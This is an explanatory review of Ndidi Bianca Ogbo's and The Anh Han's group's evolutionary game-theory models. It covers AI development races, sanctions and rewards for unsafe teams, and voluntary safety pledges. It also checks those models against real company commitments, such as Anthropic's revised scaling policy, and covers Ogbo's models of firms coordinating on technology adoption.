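# Ndidi Bianca Ogbo and the Han group's models of AI races and safety commitments

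## The 2020 model of an AI race and what it assumes

Ndidi Bianca Ogbo is a computer scientist who works with evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in a population whose members tend to copy whoever earns more. She studied information systems and e-business at Oxford Brookes University, worked as a business analyst and business intelligence consultant, and began teaching part-time at Teesside University in 2021. According to her Teesside staff profile, *Bianca Ogbo*, she received her PhD and became a full-time lecturer in 2023. She has since moved to Ravensbourne University London, where she leads the undergraduate course in business computing, according to the university's *Dr Bianca Ogbo*.

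The Anh Han at Teesside developed the 2020 AI race model with Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco C. Santos and Tom Lenaerts, in Lisbon and Brussels. The group's work on AI safety starts with this model. Ogbo did not write it, but her models use the same method. Her first-author papers are about firms that choose between technologies and can make commitments to each other beforehand. She is also one of many co-authors of work on AI regulation.

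The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on large-scale risks from technology, funded the research. Its *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023) lists the grant to Han as $224,747, but Han and his co-authors were already acknowledging the grant in January 2020. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts had set out the plan in 2019 in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*. An earlier game-theoretic model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explained why a team might skimp on safety to finish first. Han and his co-authors wanted to know how teams change their behaviour over time as they watch one another, and whether rewards or penalties could help.

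### From payoffs to a prediction

The method starts from a table of payoffs and ends with a forecast of which behaviour prevails. Picture 100 teams, each with a fixed strategy. They race against one another in pairs, and a team's average payoff is its fitness. Every so often some team A looks at another team B and copies B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))),

where f_A and f_B are the two payoffs. This curve is the Fermi function, and β sets how much the payoffs count. At β = 0 copying is a coin toss. As β grows, a team almost always copies a better earner and almost never a worse one.

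Copying alone would eventually leave every team with the same strategy, so the model adds mutation, in which a team very occasionally tries a strategy at random. If mutations are rare enough, each one dies out or takes over the whole population before the next arrives. The chance that a lone mutant takes over is its fixation probability, which is 1 in 100 for a population of 100 if payoffs have no effect. The fixation probabilities for all pairs of strategies define a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between uniform populations (everyone safe, everyone unsafe). The chain's stationary distribution is the share of time that the population spends in each of these states over the long run. A frequency of 90% for unsafe play therefore means that the whole population is unsafe 90% of the time, not that 90% of teams are unsafe at any given time.

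Much of the algebra needs only a shortcut called risk-dominance. Strategy A is risk-dominant over B if a lone A is more likely to take over a population of Bs than a lone B is to take over a population of As. In a large population, this is true when A's payoffs against A and against B add up to more than B's payoffs against the same two strategies.

### The race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applied these methods to teams racing for supremacy in some domain of AI. The group calls the result the DSAIR model, for "domain supremacy through AI race". The domain need not be general intelligence. In *Evolutionary game theory*, a short summary of the research, Han (2023) mentions chess, where AI surpassed people long ago, and self-driving cars.

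A team developing at normal speed takes W rounds to finish the race. In each round, a team plays either SAFE, which means following safety precautions at a cost c, or UNSAFE, which has no cost and multiplies its speed by s, a number above 1. An UNSAFE team finishes in W/s rounds. Each round, the two teams divide a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish wins a prize B, which is far larger than b, and teams that finish together share it.

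Playing UNSAFE carries two risks. A team that always does so has a probability p_r of suffering a setback and losing everything it has earned; a team that does so half the time runs half that risk. In each round, an unsafe team also has a probability p_fo of being found out, in which case it earns nothing from the market in that round. Teams can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means they open with SAFE and then copy their rival's previous move.

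The short race is the case that matters most for the group's later work. Here B/W is much bigger than b, so the prize swamps everything else and the small terms drop out. Two safe teams each earn B/2W per round. Two unsafe teams each earn s times as much, because they get there sooner, but only with probability 1 − p_r. An all-safe population therefore does better than an all-unsafe one when

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

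Whether safety spreads is a separate matter. An unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the entire prize, worth sB/W per round, and leaves its rival with almost nothing. For safety to be risk-dominant, B/2W has to exceed (1 − p_r) times the sum of sB/W and sB/2W, which works out at

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, the two boundaries lie at 0.33 and 0.78. Han and his co-authors call the region above 0.78 the compliance zone, where safety is best for the racers and they choose it. The region below 0.33 is the innovation zone, where unsafe development is best for the racers and they choose it. In the dilemma zone between them, every team would be better off if all were safe, but the population still ends up unsafe. According to Han and his co-authors, a short race calls for regulation only in the dilemma zone.

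A worked example makes the trap visible. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, used a simpler payoff matrix that leaves detection out. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100, B = 10,000 and p_r = 0.6, it gives these average payoffs per round:

| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| A safe team earns | 51 | 0.6 |
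| An unsafe team earns | 61.0 | 30.8 |

The 51 is half the prize spread over 100 rounds (50), plus half the market (2), minus the cost of safety (1). The 61 is the sum of the whole prize at the faster pace (150) and the larger share of the market (2.4), multiplied by the 40% chance of avoiding a setback.

Suppose every team starts out safe and earns 51. One team begins to cut corners and earns 61, so others copy it. As unsafe teams multiply, they meet each other more often and their earnings fall towards 30.8, about 40% less than every team earned at the start. By then a team that stayed safe earns close to 0.6, so no team has a reason to become safe again. With β = 0.1 and 100 teams, values the group uses in its own illustrations, a lone unsafe team has roughly a 65% chance of taking over a safe population. A lone safe team has practically no chance of taking over an unsafe population.

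Han and colleagues found that adding a conditionally safe strategy does not change the outcome of a short race. The threat of retaliation sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but in a short race the unsafe team gets ahead in the first round and is then almost certain to win the prize. Han and colleagues therefore turned to punishments and rewards.

The matrix measures payoffs per round. Two unsafe teams divide the same 10,000 that two safe teams would, and they come out ahead in the innovation zone only because they finish in 67 rounds instead of 100. If earnings were counted per race, the unsafe pair would do worse at almost any level of risk, so the innovation zone mostly reflects the value of getting the prize early.

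The model also assumes that a safe team that loses to an unsafe one gets only its 0.6, even in the 60% of cases where a setback wipes out the winner's gains. If the safe team could then collect the prize, the same calculation would put the upper boundary for s = 1.5 at about 0.54 instead of 0.78, and safety would be risk-dominant in the example above. The original assumption is reasonable for some disasters, such as a scandal that might close the whole market, but it looks too pessimistic for a product recall at one company.

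Finally, an unsafe team that is detected loses that round's share of the market but can still win the prize. This is why the detection probability, p_fo, appears in neither boundary. Catching every violation in every round would barely alter a short race, but that result reflects the model's mild penalty more than the effectiveness of inspection in general.

### More teams, and a longer race

Adding competitors makes the dilemma worse. With N teams, the lower boundary stays at 1 − 1/s, but the upper one moves to 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. When s = 1.5, the upper boundary is 0.78 for two teams and 0.94 for five. Han and colleagues explain that a bigger group is more likely to contain at least one team that cuts corners, and that team wins. With very many teams, the compliance zone almost disappears.

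In a long race, where W is so large that B/W is small next to b, the prize hardly matters and teams earn mainly from the market in each round. With b = 4 and c = 1 again, and no detection, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2 each if they avoid a setback, so an unsafe population earns more on average whenever p_r is below 0.5. But retaliation now works, because a one-round head start is worth little, and conditionally safe teams are risk-dominant over unsafe ones once p_r exceeds 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the population can therefore settle on safety even though teams would earn more if they all took risks. At p_r = 0.4, for instance, they earn 1 each per round when all are safe but would average 1.2 if all were unsafe.

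Han and colleagues conclude that in this part of the long race policy should promote risk-taking, and that less monitoring would raise welfare. This is the paper's most surprising recommendation, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. The sums at stake are tiny compared with those in the short race. The figure of 0.25 also depends on an odd feature of the payoff matrix. Against an unsafe rival, a conditionally safe team plays UNSAFE in every round but the first, yet the matrix assigns it no risk of a setback. If it ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise to 0.5, exactly the point at which safety becomes the better collective outcome.

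Some of the gap returns when the model includes detection, because a safe team takes the whole market in any round when its rival is found out. With p_fo = 0.3, even always-safe teams are risk-dominant from about 0.34, while all-round risk-taking gives a higher payoff up to 0.45. So the recommendation does not depend entirely on the conditional strategy. Its wording has also changed. In his 2023 summary, Han wrote of the long-term scenario that risk-taking "should be regulated for society's benefit", which is hard to reconcile with the advice to encourage it.

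### What the model takes for granted

The group's race models assume that teams have only two actions, SAFE and UNSAFE, although the Han, Pereira and Lenaerts agenda had envisaged a sliding scale of precaution. The models also assume that safety always slows a team down. In practice, some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, and some shortcuts lead to repairs that take longer than the precaution would have. Han and colleagues concede part of this when they note that unsafe behaviour, once detected, might lengthen the race, but they leave this effect out.

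There is also a winner's prize, large and indivisible except in a tie. Without it the short race and its dilemma vanish.

The model also assumes that teams imitate one another and do not look ahead. No team reasons that if it cuts corners, its rivals will follow and all will end up at 30.8. This seems a fair approximation for a large population of start-ups copying one another's habits. It fits less well for a few large laboratories whose executives study each other closely, though in the example foresight would not obviously help them, because UNSAFE gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has since reported an experiment with people in the teams' place.

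Lastly, the population is well mixed, meaning any team is equally likely to race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) drops that assumption and keeps the rest of the game.

### Whose welfare?

Han and his co-authors call an outcome socially better when the racers' average payoff is higher. This measure leaves out users, bystanders and anyone else whom an unsafe system might hurt. It also leaves out customers who gain from having a product early, so the omissions could bias the result in either direction. This matters for the advice to leave the innovation zone alone.

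Harm to outsiders need not be catastrophic to overturn that advice. With the numbers from the worked example but p_r lowered to 0.2, unsafe teams average 61.6 per round and safe ones 51, which puts the race well inside the innovation zone. The ranking would flip if each setback also harmed outsiders by more than about 53 per round for every unsafe team, which is roughly what one safe team earns. The harm may well be smaller for a faulty recommendation system, but it could be many orders of magnitude larger for the powerful systems that motivated the research.

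Han and colleagues partly answer this objection in a supplementary analysis that lets a setback spread. When an unsafe team suffers one, its safe rival also loses a fraction γ of its payoff, from nothing (γ = 0) to everything (γ = 1). In the short race the zones stay where they were, because the safe loser was earning only 0.6 to begin with, and losing part of that makes no difference next to a prize of 10,000. In the long race, sharing the risk makes unsafe play more common and the innovation zone larger, because it hurts teams that might otherwise have stayed safe. The boundary at which safety becomes collectively better does not move, because it compares a wholly safe population with a wholly unsafe one, and neither contains a safe team with an unsafe rival.

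The analysis is therefore narrower than the objection, because it divides the damage among the competitors and leaves out everyone else. This choice was deliberate and follows the 2019 agenda, which had argued that AI risk falls more on the individual developer than climate risk does. If the worst AI accidents would fall mainly on people outside the industry, the lower boundary, 1 − 1/s, is too favorable to unsafe development.

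### Does talk of a race do harm?

Another criticism concerns the word "race" itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. They argued that the description alone could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict, and they looked for framings that would favour cooperation. The Han group, which publishes papers on "the race for AI supremacy", could be criticised for encouraging the race it studies.

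Han and his co-authors seem to have accepted the point. In their preprint, they described an AI race as already under way. The published version, *To Regulate or Not* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2020), has "an Idealised AI Race" in its title and an "alleged" race in its abstract. In it they invoke the Thomas theorem, a sociological principle that a situation people believe to be real has real consequences. If enough companies believe they are racing, they will act as if they are, which makes it worth knowing how companies behave in a race.

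That is a good defence of studying the race, but it answers the worry about spreading the idea less well, because belief in the race is fixed in the model. Every team is in the race from the start, and none can be talked out of it. The preprint lists rhetoric and framing among the factors that might strongly affect the outcome and that future work should add.

The essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) renew this criticism in a sharper form, arguing that the picture of a contest between the United States and China is powerful because it is self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project behind the collection, goes further in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, arguing that AI has no finish line at which one nation wins.

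If Harding is right that there is no finish line, there is also no final prize, which is a problem for the model's B. The closest equivalent in the DSAIR model is a long race, where the case for restraining unsafe teams is weakest. Harding would presumably not draw that conclusion, because her argument depends on what rivals could gain by working together, and in this game two teams can only divide a market of fixed size.

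## Sanctions, rewards and voluntary safety commitments in the race model

Safe teams lose a short race because they are slower, so Han's group next studied ways to change a team's speed. In the incentives paper that supplied the worked example, Han and colleagues add two kinds of safe team to the model. When a rival plays UNSAFE, a punisher cuts the rival's speed by s_β from the next round on and gives up s_α of its own speed to do so. A rewarder also gives up some of its own speed, but to raise a safe rival's speed by s_β. In practice, a punisher might report misconduct to the authorities or refuse to collaborate with the offender, and a rewarder might share staff or knowledge.

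### When punishment works and when it goes too far

Suppose first that punishing costs as much speed as it takes away. With s = 1.5 and s_α = s_β = 1, the unsafe team drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher stops altogether. The unsafe team still wins the prize, but it needs 198 rounds instead of 67. The prize is then worth about 50 per round to it instead of 150, before any allowance for setbacks. In a race that lasts r rounds under punishment, punishers are risk-dominant over unsafe teams when

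p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

In this example the boundary is 0.60, compared with 0.78 for safe teams that do not punish. Stronger punishment lowers it further. Once s_α reaches s, neither team can finish, and the boundary falls to 1 − 1/s, the bottom of the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues point out that this is unusual, because in most models of cooperation punishment helps only if it harms the punisher far less than the target.

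The result again depends on counting earnings per round, because the slowed team still collects the whole prize. Punishment also does not end unsafe development permanently. When every team is safe, punishers have nobody to punish and earn the same as other safe teams, so they can die out by chance. Unsafe teams can then take over again until punishers return.

Punishment is more powerful when it slows the punisher less, but it can then leave teams worse off. If s_α is only 0.3, the punisher's speed falls to 0.7 while its target's falls to 0.5, so the punisher wins. By the paper's payoffs, it earns about 71.5 per round and the unsafe team less than 2, whatever the risk of a setback. At p_r = 0.2, in the innovation zone, two unsafe teams earn 61.6 each. A lone punisher among them earns 71.5, so others copy it, but once all have switched, they earn only 51 each. Han and colleagues call this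 over-regulation. In a short race it can happen only if the punisher ends up faster than its target, because a punisher that loses the race gets almost nothing from it.

### Why rewards are gentler

Rewarders are risk-dominant over unsafe teams when p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s), so a reward helps only if it adds more speed than it takes away. With s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, which Han and colleagues use in one illustration, the boundary falls to 0.44. But rewarders stay rare because ordinary safe teams always do better, since they receive rewards without giving any. Rewarders help safety mainly by displacing unsafe teams, and ordinary safe teams then displace the rewarders.

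This free-riding is also why rewards do not over-regulate. In the innovation zone, ordinary safe teams replace the rewarders and unsafe teams then replace the safe ones, so the population ends up where it would have been without rewards. Han and colleagues count that as a success, but their payoffs give some reason to doubt it. With the same generous reward, two rewarders would each earn 126 per round at no risk, while two unsafe teams could never earn more than 77. The racers would be better off if they all rewarded each other, but the model gives them no way to reach that outcome.

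In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe development at least as much as rewards do. The exception is a reward that slows the giver considerably but speeds up the recipient by much more. If teams can use either tool, punishers drive out rewarders. Han and colleagues therefore advise rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. In The Conversation, members of the group also advised regulating short "AI sprints" first and avoiding a single rule for every race.

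Unequal connections between teams can reduce the need for these tools. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placing teams on a regular grid changes little, but the dilemma zone shrinks, without vanishing, on networks where a few teams race against many rivals and most race against few. On these networks, making the best-connected teams permanently safe leads many others to act safely too. The benefit largely disappears when each team's payoff is divided by its number of rivals, so it depends on well-connected teams earning more because they run more races.

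### A pledge before the race

Advice that varies with the risk is difficult to follow, because regulators often learn how dangerous a technology is only after people have adopted it. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) proposed a rule that regulators can apply without knowing the risk. Before a race, two teams may agree to play SAFE in every round. The agreement holds only if both accept, and committing lowers a team's payoff by ε per round. A team that pledges and then develops unsafely can be punished, but a team that refuses to pledge cannot, whatever risks it takes.

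The model has five strategies. In their names, AS means always safe, AU means always unsafe and PS means punisher, and "in" or "out" indicates whether a team is willing to pledge.

| Strategy | Pledges? | If both teams have pledged | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | SAFE, never punishes | UNSAFE |
| PS | Yes | SAFE, punishes a breach | UNSAFE |
| AU-in | Yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
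| AS-out | No | – | SAFE |
| AU-out | No | – | UNSAFE |

The last column shows why a team would pledge. AS-in and PS teams develop safely only with a partner that has also pledged, and unsafely with one that has refused. A refuser therefore can't beat them as easily as it could beat a slow, safe rival.

The figures below for the worked example are calculated from the paper's payoffs. At p_r = 0.6, two punishers who commit earn 51 − ε each, and two refusers earn 30.8 each. A punisher that meets a refuser has no agreement to keep, so both develop unsafely and earn 30.8. A lone punisher among refusers therefore does no worse than they do, whereas an ordinary safe team in its place would earn 0.6. Once there are two punishers, they earn 51 − ε each when they meet, and commitment spreads. At p_r = 0.2, two refusers earn 61.6 each, more than 51 − ε, so refusal spreads.

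Han and colleagues give no value for ε in their lists of parameters. At p_r = 0.6, ε could be as high as about 20 per round before committing stopped being worthwhile, or about 10 if a team had to pay it even when its partner refused.

Choosing whether to pledge therefore means comparing a safe pair with an unsafe pair, the same comparison that sets the lower edge of the dilemma zone. If ε is small and cheats are kept in check, the level of risk at which safe behaviour takes over drops from 0.78 to about 0.33 for s = 1.5, and the dilemma zone almost disappears. This doesn't require a regulator to estimate the risk or the speed advantage.

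However, the pledge serves only the racers' joint interest. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, teams will refuse to pledge in some of the cases where the public most needs them to. The model also covers only agreements between two teams. In a race among five, cutting corners in response to one team's refusal could hurt the three that were willing to commit.

### Cheats, peers and institutions

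An AU-in team pledges to be safe and then breaks the pledge. At p_r = 0.6 it earns 61 − ε against an AS-in team, which keeps its pledge and earns almost nothing, so pledges without sanctions fail in this model. Han and colleagues compare two punishments that each reduce the AU-in team's speed by 1. One also reduces the punisher's speed by 0.3, and the other reduces it by 1.

With either punishment, refusers (AU-out) dominate at low risk, where the racers do best by taking risks. Punishers dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out dominates from there upwards. The main benefit of the pledge depends on what punishment costs:

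- When punishment is cheap, the pledge prevents over-regulation. Without it, punishers suppress unsafe development across much of the innovation zone.
- When punishment is costly, the pledge reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone. Without it, unsafe teams remain common across much of that zone.

Costly punishment lets some cheats survive. With the paper's payoffs at p_r = 0.6, a cheat that meets a punisher earns about 22, compared with the 51 that two honest teams earn, so a team does worse by cheating in a population of punishers. But a punisher that meets a cheat earns about −1, so punishers cannot easily displace cheats that are already common.

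In the second version of the model, PS is removed and an outside institution slows any team that breaks an agreement. Han and colleagues suggest the European Union or the United Nations as examples. The results are similar, although halving the sanction weakens the effect in the dilemma zone. The model leaves out the institution's own costs. *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, a two-page summary by Han, Santos and colleagues, compares three regimes: no incentives, sanctions for all unsafe teams, and sanctions only for unsafe teams that pledged. It concludes that only the third reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone without affecting the innovation zone.

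One robustness check is hard to interpret because its descriptions conflict. A footnote reports similar safety outcomes in a variant where committers play SAFE whether or not there is an agreement. The appendix captions in the preprint by Han and colleagues instead describe a variant where AU-in always plays SAFE, even though AU-in is the strategy that breaks agreements. The journal version has the same mismatch. "AU-in" is probably a slip for AS-in, because the captions still have PS playing UNSAFE when there is no agreement.

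If so, the check does not test the central mechanism. If PS also played SAFE regardless, a refuser at p_r = 0.6 would earn 61 against it, more than the 51 − ε from committing, so there would be no reason to pledge. It is also odd that AS-out does so well at high risk in the main results, because committers exploit AS-out teams under the rules as stated. That pattern would fit the variant better, and the variant's reported pattern would fit the main model, so the two sets of results may have been swapped. Safe development prevails at high risk in both, so the policy conclusion still holds.

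### Could anyone enforce it?

The main objection to the policy conclusion is that the model makes enforcement easy. Each team knows before the race whether its rival has pledged and sees a breach after one round, and the sanction takes effect at once. Han and colleagues accept that pledges need enforcement and present their proposal as a correction to "soft law", meaning codes and standards that governments cannot directly enforce. They say ordinary contracts could make the pledges binding, but expect that a global race would need an international institution, which is much harder to set up.

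Moderately good monitoring could deter cheating, provided that the sanction is as swift and severe as the model assumes. Suppose that punishing barely reduces the punisher's own payoff, and that a breach is either caught after the first round or never caught. Under the paper's payoffs, a 17% chance of being caught is enough at p_r = 0.6 to make cheating unprofitable in a population of punishers. The chance has to be about 31% for punishers to be risk-dominant over cheats. At p_r = 0.4, cheating is more tempting, and the two figures rise to 45% and 54%.

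Another problem with peer punishment is that the punisher gains from it. When punishing sets the punisher back only a little, a team earns 71.5 against a rival it has caught cheating and only 51 against an honest one. Punishers in the model act only on actual breaches, but a real company with the power to slow a competitor would have a strong motive to accuse it falsely. This seems a good reason to prefer an independent institution.

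Breaches of real pledges can be hard to see. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their eight commitments to the US government, made from 2023 onwards. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

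A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its commitment, which does not prove a breach. The companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and some may protect their weights well but keep quiet about it for security reasons. However, a rival or regulator relying on public information could not distinguish these companies from ones that had broken their commitments.

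A promise to publish something is easier to check. Twenty companies signed the safety commitments of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which included publishing a safety framework. Eight of them had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Neither set of pledges carried a penalty, so neither tests the group's main result, which is about pledges with sanctions. Poor compliance is roughly what the model predicts when s_β is zero. The high scores of some companies fit the model less well, since they suggest that reputation or internal commitment can partly substitute for a sanction. Wang and colleagues could not establish what the companies would have done without the pledges, so the pledges' effect is also unclear. A long list of signatories does not show that companies would still sign if a breach could make them lose the race.

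Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which two firms choose when to release a product. The firms ignore unenforced pledges and release too early, but they can hold each other to a later date if breaches are visible and punished. This preliminary paper supports the group's reasoning about incentives, but it too assumes the enforcement that critics doubt.

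### Anthropic's change of policy

Qi treats a decision by the AI company Anthropic as direct confirmation that voluntary commitments give way under competition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic calls the goals in its new safety roadmap "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

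Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. It had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem" in which a developer that paused would let those with the weakest protections set the pace. The safe team that earns 0.6 is in a similar position. But the company also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so the revision anticipated competitive pressure rather than responding to a lost race, which makes it weaker support than Qi suggests.

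Anthropic's account, though self-reported, also contains evidence against the model. The company said that the original policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards, which it activated in May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In the race model, an unenforced pledge should not achieve that much. However, the trouble with thresholds makes enforcement harder. In the model, SAFE and UNSAFE are clearly distinct, but Anthropic could not always tell which safeguards its policy required.

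The new policy also contains something like the model's conditional pledge. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their overall standard, delaying its own development if necessary. Version 3.4, issued in July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Unlike an AS-in or PS team, Anthropic does not threaten to drop its safeguards when others refuse, so a rival loses less by refusing than it would in the model, and no one can punish a breach. Anthropic also concedes in the February text that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions have been met, whereas every team in the model has that information before the race begins.

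## Ogbo's models of commitment between firms adopting technology

The firms in Ogbo's first-author papers face what game theorists call an anti-coordination problem, in which a pair earns most by choosing differently but each firm wants the better choice for itself. Under a safety pledge, by contrast, every team is meant to do the same thing. Ogbo and Han first modelled the firms' problem in *Emergence of coordination with asymmetric benefits via prior commitment*, a 2019 conference paper. Teesside links the paper to Han's grant for research on AI races, though its subject is coordination in general. Ogbo, Elragig and Han then extended the model from pairs to groups in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, which came out as a preprint in 2020 and in the journal *Adaptive Behavior* in 2022.

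### Two firms and a deal

Two firms compete in one market. Each adopts a high-benefit technology (H) or a low-benefit one (L), with benefits b_H and b_L and costs c_H and c_L. If both adopt the same technology, each gets only a fraction α of the benefit, so a low α means fierce competition. A firm's payoffs are:

| | Rival chooses H | Rival chooses L |
|---|---|---|
| Firm chooses H | a = αb_H − c_H | b = b_H − c_H |
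| Firm chooses L | c = b_L − c_L | d = αb_L − c_L |

The letters a to d stand for the four payoffs. The b and c here are unrelated to the market benefit and safety cost from the race model.

Ogbo and her co-authors use two examples, called Game 1 and Game 2 in her 2025 paper. Both technologies cost 1 and b_L is 2, while b_H is 6 in Game 1 and 3 in Game 2. With α = 0.5, two firms that both choose H in Game 1 earn 2 each. If one chose L instead, it would earn 1 and its rival 5, which is more in total but worse for the firm with L. H is the better choice in Game 1 whatever the rival does. In Game 2, two firms that both choose H earn only 0.5 each. If one chose L instead, it would earn 1 and its rival 2, so a firm whose rival has chosen H does better with L.

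Firms can secure the split with a prior commitment. One firm pays a cost ε to arrange a deal in which the two adopt different technologies and the firm with H compensates the firm with L. In a fair deal, both end up with (b + c − ε)/2. With ε = 1 in Game 1, a proposer that takes H earns 5, spends 1 arranging the deal and pays its partner 1.5, which leaves each firm with 2.5. If the other firm refuses, the proposer adopts H, so the refuser gains nothing from the proposer's willingness to compromise. The safety pledge in the race model protects committed teams in the same way.

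A firm that accepts a deal and then breaks it owes compensation δ. For fair deals, Ogbo and colleagues show that proposers are risk-dominant over every kind of firm that never proposes when

ε < b + c − 2 max(a, d) and δ > (3ε − b − c + 2 max(a, d))/4.

Under the first condition, a deal must cost less to arrange than the two firms gain by adopting different technologies. At α = 0.5 this gain is 2 in both games, and if ε = 1, the compensation for a breach only has to exceed 0.25.

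Deals become less worthwhile as competition eases. In Game 1, proposers are risk-dominant up to α = 0.658 if ε is 0.1, but only up to 0.583 if ε is 1 and 0.5 if ε is 2. When α is above two-thirds, two H firms earn more than they would from a split, even if deals were free. In some simulations, the option to commit lowers average payoffs.

This makes one of the paper's recommendations look doubtful. When proposers can offer unequal terms, the average payoff is highest if they keep most of the gain in a fierce market and give most of it away in a mild one. Ogbo and colleagues conclude that proposers in a mild market should be generous. But at α = 0.9 in Game 1, two H firms earn 4.4 each, while a split averages at most 3. Generosity probably raises the average there because generous proposers earn less and die out, which ends the unhelpful deals.

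The model's definition of cheating also nearly guarantees that cheating is unattractive. Cheats accept a deal and then adopt the opposite technology from the one they agreed to. A cheat that should have taken L ends up competing over H, where it earns 2 minus the penalty instead of 2.5. Ogbo and colleagues acknowledge that such cheats have little to gain. A more obvious way to cheat would be to take H as agreed and then withhold the compensation, but no firm in this model does that.

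### Groups and networks

In the group version, N firms share a market in which up to μ of them can adopt H without reducing one another's benefit. If k > μ firms adopt H, each gets only αμ/k of the benefit, and a similar rule applies to L. The best arrangement has exactly μ firms adopting H. Proposers offer this arrangement with equal earnings for everyone, and a single refusal cancels it.

With five firms, μ = 2 and the Game 1 numbers, the best arrangement earns each firm 2.6 on average, before the cost of the deal. If all five adopt H, they earn 0.2 each. Because this gap is large, proposers are risk-dominant over firms that refuse deals and adopt H as long as ε is below 12. The limit is much lower, 1.05, against firms that accept deals but never propose one, because these firms get the full 2.6 without paying the cost. In the two-firm game, the fair compensation spreads that cost over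 both partners, but in the group game only proposers pay it.

Ogbo and colleagues report that commitment matters most when a group needs a real mixture of technologies. In their simulations with five firms, proposers are most common at intermediate values of μ, especially in Game 2, and they fail at μ = 5, where everyone can adopt H without competing. The limit on ε follows a slightly different pattern in Game 1, rising from 0.88 at μ = 1 to 1.23 at μ = 4, then dropping to zero at μ = 5. By this measure, deals are worthwhile whenever the market cannot support H for everyone, even if only one firm has to forgo it.

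The firms in all these models meet at random. *Shake on it*, a 2022 conference paper by Ogbo, Theodor Cimpeanu, Alessandro Di Stefano and Han, studies networks of technology firms instead. Ogbo's doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Technology Adoption Coordination and the Application of Commitment* (2023), brings together the pairwise and group models and adds two networks, a square grid and a scale-free network in which a few firms have many connections and most have few. Commitments improve coordination and average payoffs on both networks, particularly in very competitive markets. Without commitments, firms do slightly better on the scale-free network than on the grid. With commitments, average payoffs are about the same on both networks when the market is very competitive, and slightly lower on the scale-free network when competition is weak.

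The thesis concludes that network structure makes little difference, but in the race model a few well-connected teams can shrink the dilemma zone considerably. So the effect of unequal connections seems to depend on the game, and a finding about networks of technology firms would be a poor guide to networks of AI developers.

### Paying firms to join, or to keep their word

In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) add an outside institution with a limited budget. It can pay firms to join an agreement or spend the money on making them comply once they have joined.

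A firm's strategy specifies whether it joins agreements, which technology (H or L) it adopts by default when there is no agreement, and whether it keeps the agreements it joins, which makes eight strategies in all. A firm that breaks an agreement adopts its default. If this is H, it takes the better technology and pays its partner nothing, a kind of cheating that was not in the first model. A cheat whose default is L is harder to spot, because when it meets an honest partner it takes L and accepts the compensation, as a compliant firm might.

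The institution has a budget of u per firm. It spends a share γ on rewarding firms that are willing to join. It spends the rest, (1 − γ)u, on either rewarding firms that comply or punishing firms that don't. Ogbo and colleagues compare these two schemes, assuming that both are equally efficient, so that spending 1 raises or lowers a firm's payoff by 1.

The design comes from Han's *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021), published in a journal in 2022. Han's players face a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Given a sufficient budget, rewards produced more cooperation than punishments. With u = 2 and nothing set aside for participation, players who commit and comply could prevail up to a joining cost of 6 under rewards but only 2 under punishment. This is because a reward for compliance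 also makes joining more attractive, while a fine doesn't affect players who refuse to join. Paying players to participate improved both schemes, but it improved punishment more.

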